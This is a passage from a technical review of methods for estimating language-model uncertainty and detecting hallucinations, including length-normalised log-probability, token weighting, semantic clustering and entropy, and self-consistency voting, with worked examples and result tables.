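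where $m$ is the length and $\alpha$ is adjustable. At $\alpha = 0$ this leaves the total unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ranks long outputs almost as an ordinary average would, although the scores themselves are about six times as large.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* divides by length for a different purpose, to compare outputs for different inputs. Distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so the paper divides all its uncertainty measures by length. For the single best output, one of these measures is the negative per-token log-probability, computed from several models combined. Its prediction-rejection ratio was between 0.66 and 0.72 on three speech-recognition sets, 0.46 on translation into German and 0.39 on translation into French. The average entropy of the token distributions did worse on all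 five, probably because it includes uncertainty about tokens that the model never wrote.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) provides the best early evidence that per-token log-probability (Seq-Logprob) can detect hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues ran a German–English system on about 1.3 million sentences, selected translations that various detectors had flagged, and had professional translators label 3,415 of them. Of these, 294 were hallucinations, defined as translations detached from the source text. Seq-Logprob was the best detector that didn't need a human translation to compare with, and it did about as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that does need one. However, in a random sample of 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged, a third were correct.

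This result is weaker evidence about factual questions than it seems. A typical hallucination in the study was "The staff were very friendly and helpful", given as the translation of a sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view. Such an output is wrong from beginning to end, so averaging over its tokens loses little information. Guerreiro and colleagues counted mistranslated names and dates as ordinary errors, not hallucinations, but when a language model answers a factual question, the only error is often a wrong name or date. Their comparison also left out total log-probability, so it can't show that dividing by length made the score work.

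Language-model researchers adopted the length-normalised score anyway. According to Bakman and colleagues, it became the score usually used in probability-based uncertainty measures for question answering, including an early form of semantic entropy.

### One doubtful name among easy tokens

Suppose a model answers a question with a sentence of 20 tokens. The name that answers the question has probability 0.10, and each of the other 19 tokens has probability 0.99. The total log-probability is

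$$\log 0.10 + 19\log 0.99 = -2.30 - 0.19 = -2.49,$$

and dividing by 20 gives −0.12. If the model had given the name alone, it would have scored −2.30. A one-word answer with probability 0.88 would also score about −0.12, so the filter can't distinguish a name that the model considers 10% likely from one that it considers 88% likely.

Padding makes this worse. Adding a token with probability $q$ raises the average whenever $\log q$ is above the current average. Another 20 tokens at 0.99 raise the score from −0.12 to −0.07, although the name is as doubtful as before. With only 24 such tokens in total, the answer with the 10% name outranks a one-word answer with probability 0.90. Padding can never raise total log-probability, because each token's log-probability is at most zero.

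The same thing can happen inside a single name. Bakman and colleagues give the example of "Shakespeare", which a model may write as "Shake" followed by "speare". After "Shake", "speare" is almost certain. If "Shake" has probability 0.40 and "speare" 0.99, the average log-probability is −0.46, while a name of equal probability that fits in one token would score about −0.92. The score therefore depends partly on how the model's vocabulary splits a name.

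Malinin and Gales found an extreme case of easy tokens while testing whether uncertainty could identify unfamiliar input. When they gave French sentences to their English–German translation system, it often copied them with high confidence, because each copied token was easy to predict. The normalised score of the best output had an AUROC of 0.185 for detecting French, far worse than guessing. A filter using this score would have kept the copied French and withheld ordinary translations.

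Irrelevant tokens can also be hard to predict. In an example from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. The word "density" carries the meaning, but "of" contributes far more uncertainty. The researchers measured each token's relevance by deleting it and checking how much the meaning changed. When OPT-13B, an older open model, answered questions about short texts, most tokens had little relevance, but together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. Averaging over all tokens can therefore hide uncertainty about the fact or give too much weight to uncertainty about the phrasing.

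### Uncertainty that falls as answers grow

If padding raises the score, longer answers should look more certain on average. Vashurin and colleagues found this in their study of answer length. The table gives the slopes of their fitted lines for Llama 3.1 8B, after rescaling. A positive slope in the uncertainty columns means that longer answers look less reliable.

| Task | Uncertainty from total log-probability | Uncertainty from per-token log-probability | Measured quality |
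|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (2014 set) | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.027 |
| Summarisation (XSum) | 0.142 | −0.261 | 0.062 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.277 |

For translation, dividing by length replaces the original length bias with a much smaller one in the opposite direction. For summaries, the new bias is larger than the original. For maths, accuracy falls as answers get longer, so uncertainty should rise with length. It does when measured by total log-probability, but it falls when measured by the per-token score.

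Their correction, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, estimates the effect of length from data. It fits a line that predicts an answer's uncertainty $u$ from its length $|y|$, and keeps the part that the line fails to predict:

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha|y| + \beta).$$

Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.40 for 10-token answers and 0.20 for 40-token answers. Subtracting the prediction gives −0.05 for a 10-token answer with uncertainty 0.35 and +0.10 for a 40-token answer with uncertainty 0.30. The longer answer looked more reliable before the correction, but it is unusually uncertain for its length, so the correction ranks it as less reliable.

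If quality really changes with length, subtracting the whole trend would discard useful information. For summaries and maths, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality as well. Answers then get a higher uncertainty if their length is one at which answers tend to be worse. This version needs graded answers, while the simpler one needs only outputs.

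The next table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B. The translation column averages the published results for eight test sets, with quality measured by COMET.

| Score | Translation | Summarisation | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Total log-probability, corrected | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Per-token log-probability | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
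| Per-token log-probability, corrected | **0.49** | **0.37** | **0.38** |

Without the correction, per-token log-probability works better than total log-probability for translation and summaries, but slightly worse for maths. With the correction, the per-token score is at least as good on all three. On maths, the correction restored the link between length and error, and per-token log-probability gained 0.09, averaged over Llama and Google's Gemma 2 9B, while total log-probability gained nothing.

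The correction takes little work and is probably worth trying for anyone who already has a few hundred outputs. However, it assumes that the effect of length is linear, and using it requires knowing whether quality depends on length for the task. It also does nothing about dilution among answers of the same length. Two 20-token answers get the same adjustment, even if the model's uncertainty is about the name in one and only about the phrasing in the other.

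### Weighting the tokens that matter

Another approach is to use a weighted average, so that the tokens that carry the answer count for more. Duan and colleagues' version, SAR, deletes each token in turn, uses a separate model to measure how much the meaning changes, and scales the results so that the weights add up to 1. If the doubtful name in the 20-token sentence gets a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the score is −1.84 instead of −0.12.

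MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, stays closer to equal weighting by giving each token the average of its importance and the equal share $1/N$. With an importance of 0.8, the name's weight is 0.425 and the score is −0.98. MARS assigns importance by phrase, which keeps the pieces of a name together, and a small trained model supplies the weights in one pass. Bakman and colleagues found that MARS worked about as well when each phrase's importance went only to its least certain token as when all the tokens shared it. Giving it only to the most certain token lowered AUROC for one model on TriviaQA from about 0.75 to 0.70, as the "Shakespeare" example would suggest.

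MARS beat the plain per-token score of the model's most likely answer in all 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. The average gain in AUROC was 2.8 percentage points and the largest was 5.8. On 415 medical questions, where answers often ran to several sentences, the gain was only 0.5 points. These comparisons don't include total log-probability, so they show that weighting tokens works better than averaging them equally, but not that it works better than using the total.

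Duan and colleagues make that comparison, but for scores averaged over five samples rather than for a single answer. Across four chat models and two question sets, the mean AUROC was 0.675 for the average total, 0.644 for the length-normalised version and 0.678 for the version with weighted tokens. Normalisation lowered AUROC in seven of the eight settings. Weighting the tokens recovered the loss but gained almost nothing over the original total. Raising an answer's score when other samples resembled it improved AUROC much more, to 0.727, and this method is closer to counting clusters than to reweighting tokens.

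*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's uncertainty about its next word into uncertainty about what to mention next, how to phrase it and what is true. Only the last kind matters to a hallucination filter. The paper's score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it by putting the model's alternative words into the text and using an entailment model to check whether the meaning stays the same, contradicts the original or changes the subject.

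Suppose a biography says that someone graduated in "painting", which had probability 0.30. The alternatives were "art" at 0.10, "sculpture" and "acting" at 0.10 each, and a year at 0.40. If the entailment model accepts "art" as the same claim, the words that agree have a combined probability of 0.40 and the words that contradict it have 0.20. The year belongs to a different kind of claim, so the method ignores it. The result is

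$$\text{CCP} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.20} \approx 0.67,$$

compared with a raw probability of 0.30. Function words such as "the" automatically get a value of 1, and the method multiplies the values of all the words in a claim. Easy words therefore can't dilute a doubtful one, and there is no need to divide by length. A claim with many content words can still end up with a low score, though, just as it would with total log-probability.

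*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but also shows that it is far from reliable. The paper compared claim-level scores on two benchmarks covering four European languages and 16 models. CCP performed best overall, ahead of SAR and plain token probabilities. But when CCP flagged only the most suspicious claims, up to the point of catching a fifth of the false ones, its average precision was 69%, so roughly three in ten flagged claims were true. Its entailment model can also take as long to run as the language model itself.

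Dentan and colleagues' own method, KTC, replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens such as "699" and "499" tend to appear next to the same words, so KTC treats them as conflicting facts, while it treats "an" and "the" as compatible. It gives a token high uncertainty only if several candidates are probable and contradict one another. KTC came a close second to CCP overall, reached 78% precision in the range where CCP had 69%, and ran at least eight times faster.

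### Reading the sequence instead of its average

Averaging also discards the order of the token probabilities. A sharp drop in probability at a name can produce the same mean as slightly lower probabilities throughout the answer. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the whole sequence. At each step, its detector takes 20 log-probabilities, covering the chosen token and its leading alternatives, and a few summaries such as entropy. A small neural network processes the sequence in both directions and estimates the chance that the answer contains a hallucination. Unlike per-token log-probability, this detector needs training, and the paper used about 60,000 labelled answers.

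Across ten groups of tasks, with probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT had a macro-F1 of 0.67 and perplexity had 0.34. Perplexity ranks answers exactly as per-token log-probability does. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising hallucinated and faithful answers, and a detector that gives every answer the same label would score about 0.33.

That gap exaggerates the weakness of the average. Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, and each method had to use a single threshold for all ten groups. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, perplexity had a macro-F1 of only 0.26, but its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.71 for HALT. Perplexity therefore ranked those answers better than chance, but the shared threshold was a poor fit for them. On another set, FAVA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, and HALT had 0.61.

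Comparing trained detectors with each other is a fairer test of whether the sequence matters. Standard classifiers given only summary statistics of each answer reached at most 0.43, while a version of HALT that used only the chosen token's log-probability at each step reached 0.59. Perplexity averages these same log-probabilities, so much of the useful information seems to lie in how they change over the course of an answer. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so it doesn't explain the result.

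Other models wrote most of these answers, and Llama only assigned probabilities to them. When Shapiro and colleagues had Llama write its own answers, AUROC ranged from 0.90 on questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.59 on summaries. The detector also transfers poorly between language models, so each one needs its own. When the detector trained on Llama's probabilities was applied to those of Qwen 2.5 7B, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 of a weighted random guess.

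## What does cluster size measure, and how are the clusters made?

Cluster size depends on which answers the sampler draws and which of them an equivalence test treats as the same, so either step can introduce errors. The calculation doesn't use token probabilities.

### Sorting answers into clusters

The usual method comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. A filter based on cluster size stops after the grouping. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the grouping as a loop that compares each new answer with one representative of each cluster:

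1. Draw $M$ answers to the question.
2. Open a cluster for the first answer, which becomes the cluster's representative.
3. Compare the next answer with the representative of each existing cluster. Check whether the answer entails the representative and whether the representative entails the answer.
4. If both are true for some cluster, add the answer to it. If no cluster matches, open a new one with this answer as its representative.
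5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer has a cluster, then count the answers in each.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She died in May 1850" entails "She died in 1850", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the two are not equivalent. The comparison should include the question, because "Canberra" on its own is neither true nor false.

Either a general-purpose language model or a natural language inference (NLI) model can do the entailment checks. An NLI model is a smaller model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar and colleagues used both, and generally found that judging whether two answers agree is much easier for a language model than answering the original question.

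The loop makes nine comparisons of two checks each if all ten answers agree, and 45 if they all differ. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times the compute of an ordinary answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested a detector that needs cluster shares and found that responses took 7 to 34 times as long.

Using a single representative saves time but can make the result depend on the order of the answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* uses a looser rule than two-way entailment, in which two answers also match if one entails the other and the reverse direction is neutral. Under this rule "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", although the two dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first and becomes the representative, all three answers form one cluster. If "1 October 1998" comes first and "3 May 1998" second, the two dates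 form separate clusters and "1998" joins the first.

### Why counting works

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x),$$

where $C$ is the set of all strings with that meaning. The sampler draws each string $s$ with probability $p(s \mid x)$, so a sample falls into $C$ with probability $P(C \mid x)$. Out of $M$ samples, $M \cdot P(C \mid x)$ land there on average, so the expected cluster share is exactly the sum.

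Counting the samples in a cluster also accounts for wordings that never appear in the sample. Suppose a meaning has 1,000 wordings with a probability of 0.0005 each. Ten samples would contain about five of them, probably all different. Adding up the probabilities of those five strings gives 0.0025, but the cluster's share of the sample is 0.5, which matches the meaning's true probability. This makes cluster size particularly useful for sentences, where paraphrases cause the most problems for total log-probability. It also works for models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

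### How precise is a count of ten?

A cluster share is right on average, but any single estimate can be well off. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{M}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability of the meaning. At $P = 0.5$ and $M = 10$, this is 0.16, so shares of 0.3 and 0.7 are both unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

| Samples | Standard error at a true share of 0.5 | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.05 | Chance that an answer with probability 0.9 gets every sample |
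|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 8% | 0.5% |

All ten samples can agree on an answer even when the model gives it a probability well below 1. With a probability of 0.74, this happens about 5% of the time. Cluster size can also rank two answers wrongly when their probabilities are close. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the less probable answer gets more of the ten samples in 17% of runs, and the two tie in another 20%.

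The largest cluster's share also tends to be too high, because the filter picks whichever cluster happens to be largest in the sample. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger cluster's share of ten samples averages 0.62. Scoring a fixed answer, such as the greedy one, avoids this bias.

These errors matter less for ranking questions than for reading the share as a probability. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25, using Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. AUROC hardly changed. Calibration improved with more samples, but the gains began to level off at about ten.

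### What temperature does to the clusters

The cluster share estimates the probability of a meaning under the distribution that produced the samples. That distribution is the model's own only if the samples are drawn at temperature 1 and without any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

When answers have several wordings, temperature can change which meaning is most probable. Temperature acts on tokens, so lowering it favours meanings with one dominant wording over meanings with many. In the Australian example, Canberra leads Sydney by 0.50 to 0.30 at temperature 1 and by about 0.49 to 0.45 at 0.5, but at 0.25 Sydney leads by about 0.69 to 0.31. Near zero, nearly every sample is the greedy answer, "Sydney". A very low temperature therefore brings back the problem with paraphrases that clustering is meant to solve.

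Earlier work fixed the temperature in advance, at 0.5 in the 2023 paper and at 1 in the later study by Farquhar and colleagues. Lamb and colleagues instead fitted a single temperature to improve the model's token predictions on questions with known answers. One of the two criteria they considered was the log-probability of the correct tokens. They then sampled ten answers per test question at this temperature.

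The table gives AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B. The score is discrete semantic entropy, which is used to judge the greedy answer. Changing the temperature doesn't change the greedy answer, so the differences between temperatures come from the score alone.

| Question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | **0.849** |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | **0.758** |
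| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | 0.590 | 0.653 | **0.707** |

Most of the improvement came from moving from 1 to 0.5. Fitting added only one or two percentage points on the first two sets, but more than five on SQuAD. It didn't help every variant. On Natural Questions, a variant that weights clusters by likelihood did slightly better at 0.5. Fitting improved both ranking and calibration for the cluster share itself on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

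Temperature 1 reproduces the model's own distribution most faithfully, yet it gave the worst ranking in all three rows. The most faithful estimate of the model's probabilities therefore isn't necessarily the best predictor of its errors. Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including one that learns a separate temperature for each token position, but these generally did worse than a single temperature. They suggest that the flexible method adapts too closely to filler words. Fitting this way requires token probabilities, but anyone who can set the temperature and has some questions with known answers can compare a few temperatures directly.

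### Cluster size and semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, unlike cluster size, gives one score for the whole question:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid x) \log P(C \mid x).$$

It is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. The discrete version replaces each $P(C \mid x)$ with the cluster share. Four invented questions, with ten samples each, show how it differs from the size of the largest cluster:

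| Question | Cluster sizes | Largest share | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| C | 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| D | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

A and B have the same largest share, but B has more than twice the entropy. The order of C and D depends on which score is used, because the leading answer has a larger share in D but the entropy is lower in C.

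Which ranking is better depends on whether the shares are calibrated. If answers with a share of 0.5 are right half the time, the leading answers to A and B are equally reliable, and there is no good reason to rank them differently by entropy. If the shares aren't calibrated, the smaller clusters may carry extra information. We would expect a model that never learned the fact to give many scattered answers, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, while two large clusters might mean that the model has learned something relevant.

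### Counting samples or adding up probabilities

When token probabilities are available, a filter can weight the samples by them instead of counting each sample once. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give the usual estimate of a cluster's probability as

$$\hat{P}(C \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)},$$

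with both sums over the sampled answers. In practice, many implementations replace $p(s \mid x)$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, to avoid penalising long answers. The choice makes a visible difference to the ten Australian samples:

| Meaning | True probability | Cluster share | String probabilities, repeats counted | String probabilities, repeats removed | Geometric means, repeats counted |
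|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

If the sum includes repeated strings, it counts a common string's probability twice, through both the number of copies the sampler draws and the weight of each copy. "Sydney" then ties with Canberra. Removing the repeats fixes this. Geometric means help the long Melbourne sentence for the same reason it scored so well on per-token log-probability.

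The choice between counting and probability weighting seems to matter much less on real questions. McCabe and colleagues found that the two gave nearly identical distributions on average, though weighting was more robust when a very rare meaning happened to turn up too often in the sample, as Melbourne and Perth do here. Farquhar and colleagues also report similar performance for the two versions of semantic entropy. Lamb and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring clusters and concluded that the choice among them mattered less than the choice of calibration method. Counting is therefore a reasonable default, especially as it doesn't require token probabilities.

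### When the equivalence test is wrong

The equivalence test can wrongly split one meaning across several clusters or merge different meanings into one. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting makes a model look less confident than it is, and merging makes it look more confident. Drawing more samples doesn't correct these errors, because the test usually gives the same result for the same pair of strings. If it wrongly matches "Sydney" with "Canberra", all three copies of "Sydney" join the "Canberra" cluster, and that cluster's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

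Farquhar and colleagues found cases of both errors. A model was asked what encephalitis inflames and answered "brain" in some samples and "central nervous system" in others. The test put these answers in the same cluster, although only the first is right. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The test put these in separate clusters, so semantic entropy flagged a confabulation even though the answers were compatible.

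No single rule handles partial answers like "1998" correctly for every question. The looser rule that accepts one-way entailment would merge the BSkyB answers, which is probably what a user would want. But for a question about where someone was born, it would also merge "France" with "Europe", making a model that is confident only about the continent look confident about the country. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* suggests directly modelling such relations between general and specific answers.

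The error rate depends on the test. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites Lamb and colleagues for an accuracy of about 94% when a language model clusters answers to short factual questions. Most of the mistakes in that test involved splitting long-winded refusals to answer into separate clusters, which is fairly harmless for a filter.

Cheaper tests can do much worse. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested three common tools, each on 1,000 pairs of answers per experiment:

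| Tool | Pairs compared | Desired similarity | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 |
| Language model's internal representations | Contradictory answers with the same ending | Low | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | Short and long versions of a correct answer | High | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare name from the reference list | High | 0.27 |

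The first two tools respond to shared words and topics, so they would merge "The capital is Paris" with "The capital is Madrid". The entailment model wrongly splits answers that differ only in length. This weakens one of the main arguments for clustering, which is that it is supposed to remove differences in wording.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise when two answers state the same fact. It turns a question and one answer into a vector, and two answers match if their vectors are similar enough. For training data, they sampled several answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question must mean the same thing, while a right and a wrong answer must differ. Training made the vectors more similar for the first kind of pair and less similar for the second. Both kinds of pair often share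 most of their words, so the encoder had to learn to compare facts rather than wording. The researchers report that it also groups false answers that mean the same thing. Cluster size requires this because it measures agreement, whether or not the answer is true.

They put this encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores and tested them on 18 combinations of model and question set, nine of them with questions about images. AUROC rose in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the average for discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.612 to 0.724. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 seconds instead of 1.11, because the encoder processes each answer once rather than processing every pair of answers. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input lowered the best score's average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742, with a drop in all 18 combinations.

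The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the entailment model did unusually badly in this comparison. With it, discrete semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.583 on TriviaQA, whereas Lamb and colleagues got 0.755 on the same question set with Qwen 2.5 7B, also using an entailment model and temperature 1. Their prompts contained ten example answers, which probably made the samples shorter and more uniform, and so easier to match. Hoche and colleagues didn't test cluster size by itself, but it uses the same clusters as discrete semantic entropy, so a better test of whether answers match should help both.

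### Replacing random samples with a beam

Random sampling wastes effort when answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. When the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. They propose using beam search instead, which returns $M$ different strings, and weighting each string $b_i$ by its probability:

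$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}.$$

The score they mainly study is dissimilarity, the weighted average of $1 - s(b_i, y)$, where $y$ is the answer to judge and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. If $s$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others, dissimilarity is one minus the estimated probability of $y$'s cluster. Dissimilarity is therefore a graded version of cluster size that can give partial credit to a partial answer.

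A beam gives the same result on every run, but it leaves out every string that isn't among its $M$ candidates. Let $m$ be the total probability of the strings in the beam, $\delta$ the difference in average dissimilarity between strings inside and outside it, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of dissimilarity over all the model's answers. The beam has a lower mean squared error than $M$ random samples whenever

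$$(1-m)\,|\delta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues simplify this to $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or 0.842 for ten candidates, and present it as sufficient for any distribution. But the simplification sets $\sigma$ to its largest possible value, 0.5, and a smaller $\sigma$ makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the beam holds 85% of the probability, all its strings agree with the answer, and all other strings disagree. The beam then gives a dissimilarity of 0 when the true value is 0.15, an error larger than the standard error of ten random samples, 0.11. A threshold of $M/(M+1)$, about 0.91 for ten candidates, is sufficient for any distribution, because the difference between strings inside and outside the beam adds at least $m(1-m)\delta^2$ to the variance.

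Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions reached even the lower threshold, so the argument for beams rests mainly on the experiments. Averaged over six question sets, using a beam raised the prediction-rejection ratio of dissimilarity for all six models:

| Model | Ten random samples | Beam of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
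| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Half of these gains are smaller than the reported margins of error, but they are all in the same direction. On TriviaQA, a beam of three to five candidates already did well, while random sampling improved more slowly and was still behind at 15 samples. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. Longer answers have far more possible wordings, and a beam of ten covers few of them. The method also needs token probabilities, so it loses one of the main practical advantages of counting.

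### Allowing for answers that never appeared

Another way to deal with a small sample is to estimate the total probability of the strings it missed. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* treats this unobserved probability as a sign of uncertainty. In the Australian example, the probabilities of the six different strings add up to 0.90, so the unobserved probability is 0.10. The paper reports encouraging results but notes that this quantity covers only part of the uncertainty. For example, if a model splits its probability evenly between two strings and both appear in the sample, the unobserved probability is zero, although the model's output is still uncertain.

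McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of missing meanings from the counts alone, using a method from ecology. Biologists who survey a forest face a similar problem: if many species turn up only once, there are probably more that they haven't seen. If a sample of $n$ answers contains $k$ clusters, of which $f_1$ have a single member, the estimated total number of meanings is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

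The Australian sample has four clusters, two of which have only one member, so the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 meanings, one of them unseen. The formula divides by zero when every answer has its own cluster, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another.

They use the result to correct discrete semantic entropy, which is too low on average in small samples because it gives unseen meanings no probability. For the Australian sample, an adjustment of this kind raises the entropy from 1.17 to about 1.45. To test the correction, they compared estimates from ten samples with a probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples, for five models and four question sets. The corrected estimate had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending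 on the model. The clusters stayed fixed in this test. In practice, an equivalence test that splits answers too readily raises entropy, which could cancel some of the bias or make the corrected value too high.

Cluster size doesn't need this correction when the filter scores a fixed answer, because the expected share of samples in that answer's cluster equals the true probability of its meaning at any sample size. Meanings missing from the sample make the entropy estimate too low, but they don't change this expected share.

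## Which score picks the best answer among samples for one question?

A score that picks among samples only has to rank answers to the same question, so it doesn't matter if it is higher on some questions than on others. The best evidence on this task comes from maths, science and general reasoning problems, where the model writes out its working before it answers.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, self-consistency, which has a model solve the same problem many times and returns the most common final answer. It therefore chooses by cluster size. A program extracts whatever follows "The answer is" and groups samples that give the same answer, however different their reasoning, which avoids the difficulties of clustering free-form answers.

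Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and compared several ways of combining them. In a weighted vote, each sample adds its probability to the score of its final answer. This is the probability of the whole output, including the reasoning, taken either as a total or as a per-token geometric mean. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three sets of maths problems and one set of common-sense questions.

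| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no voting | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Votes weighted by total probability | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Votes weighted by per-token probability | 74.1 | **99.3** | **86.8** | **80.7** |
| Plain majority | **74.4** | **99.3** | 86.6 | **80.7** |
| Highest average total probability | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
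| Highest average per-token probability | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

Counting votes and weighting them by per-token probability worked equally well. Weighting votes by total probability did worse than a single greedy answer on three of the four tests, and averaging the per-token weights performed very poorly.

### One path, many paths and the average path

An invented example shows where these differences come from. A model solves a problem five times, using 100 tokens each time. Three samples give the correct answer, 18, and have total log-probabilities of −24, −25 and −26. One sample gives 26 and has a total of −20, and one gives 14 and has −28. The second column below scales total probabilities so that the most probable sample has a value of 1.

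| Final answer | Summed total probability | Summed per-token probability | Average per-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (three samples) | 0.03 | **2.34** | 0.78 |
| 26 (one sample) | **1.00** | 0.82 | **0.82** |
| 14 (one sample) | 0.0003 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A path whose log-probability is higher by 4 gets a vote with about 55 times the weight, so the single path to 26 outweighs the three paths to 18. Gaps of this size are common with long reasoning, so a vote weighted by total probability mostly returns the answer of the most probable path in the sample. Greedy decoding is also an approximate search for the most probable path, which probably explains why the two methods had similar accuracy on GSM8K. Short factual answers have far fewer tokens, so a single sample would dominate the vote less.

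Adding up total probabilities also leaves out the many paths to 18 that never appear in the sample, whereas the count allows for them, as it does for unseen wordings of a short answer. In a related result, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves under idealised assumptions that self-consistency never has a larger model error than a method that scores each path by its own probability, and has a smaller one whenever it merges equivalent correct paths.

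Dividing by length gives the votes nearly equal weight. Wang and colleagues found the per-token probabilities "quite close to each other", and in the example they run from 0.76 to 0.82. One sample could outvote three others only if its weight were more than three times their average. The per-token vote is therefore nearly a plain count, and its 74.1% is not evidence that per-token log-probability can pick out right answers.

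Averaging the path scores for each answer ignores how often the answer appears. An answer that appears 20 times gets the mean of 20 similar scores, while an answer that appears once gets the score of its only path. If a question has ten stray answers, one of them is likely to have an unusually high score and win. Averaging did much less damage with total probabilities, lowering accuracy on GSM8K only from 59.9% to 56.3%. Dividing by a count of at most 40 seldom changes the winner when one path is more than 40 times as probable as the others.

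### When the most common answer is right

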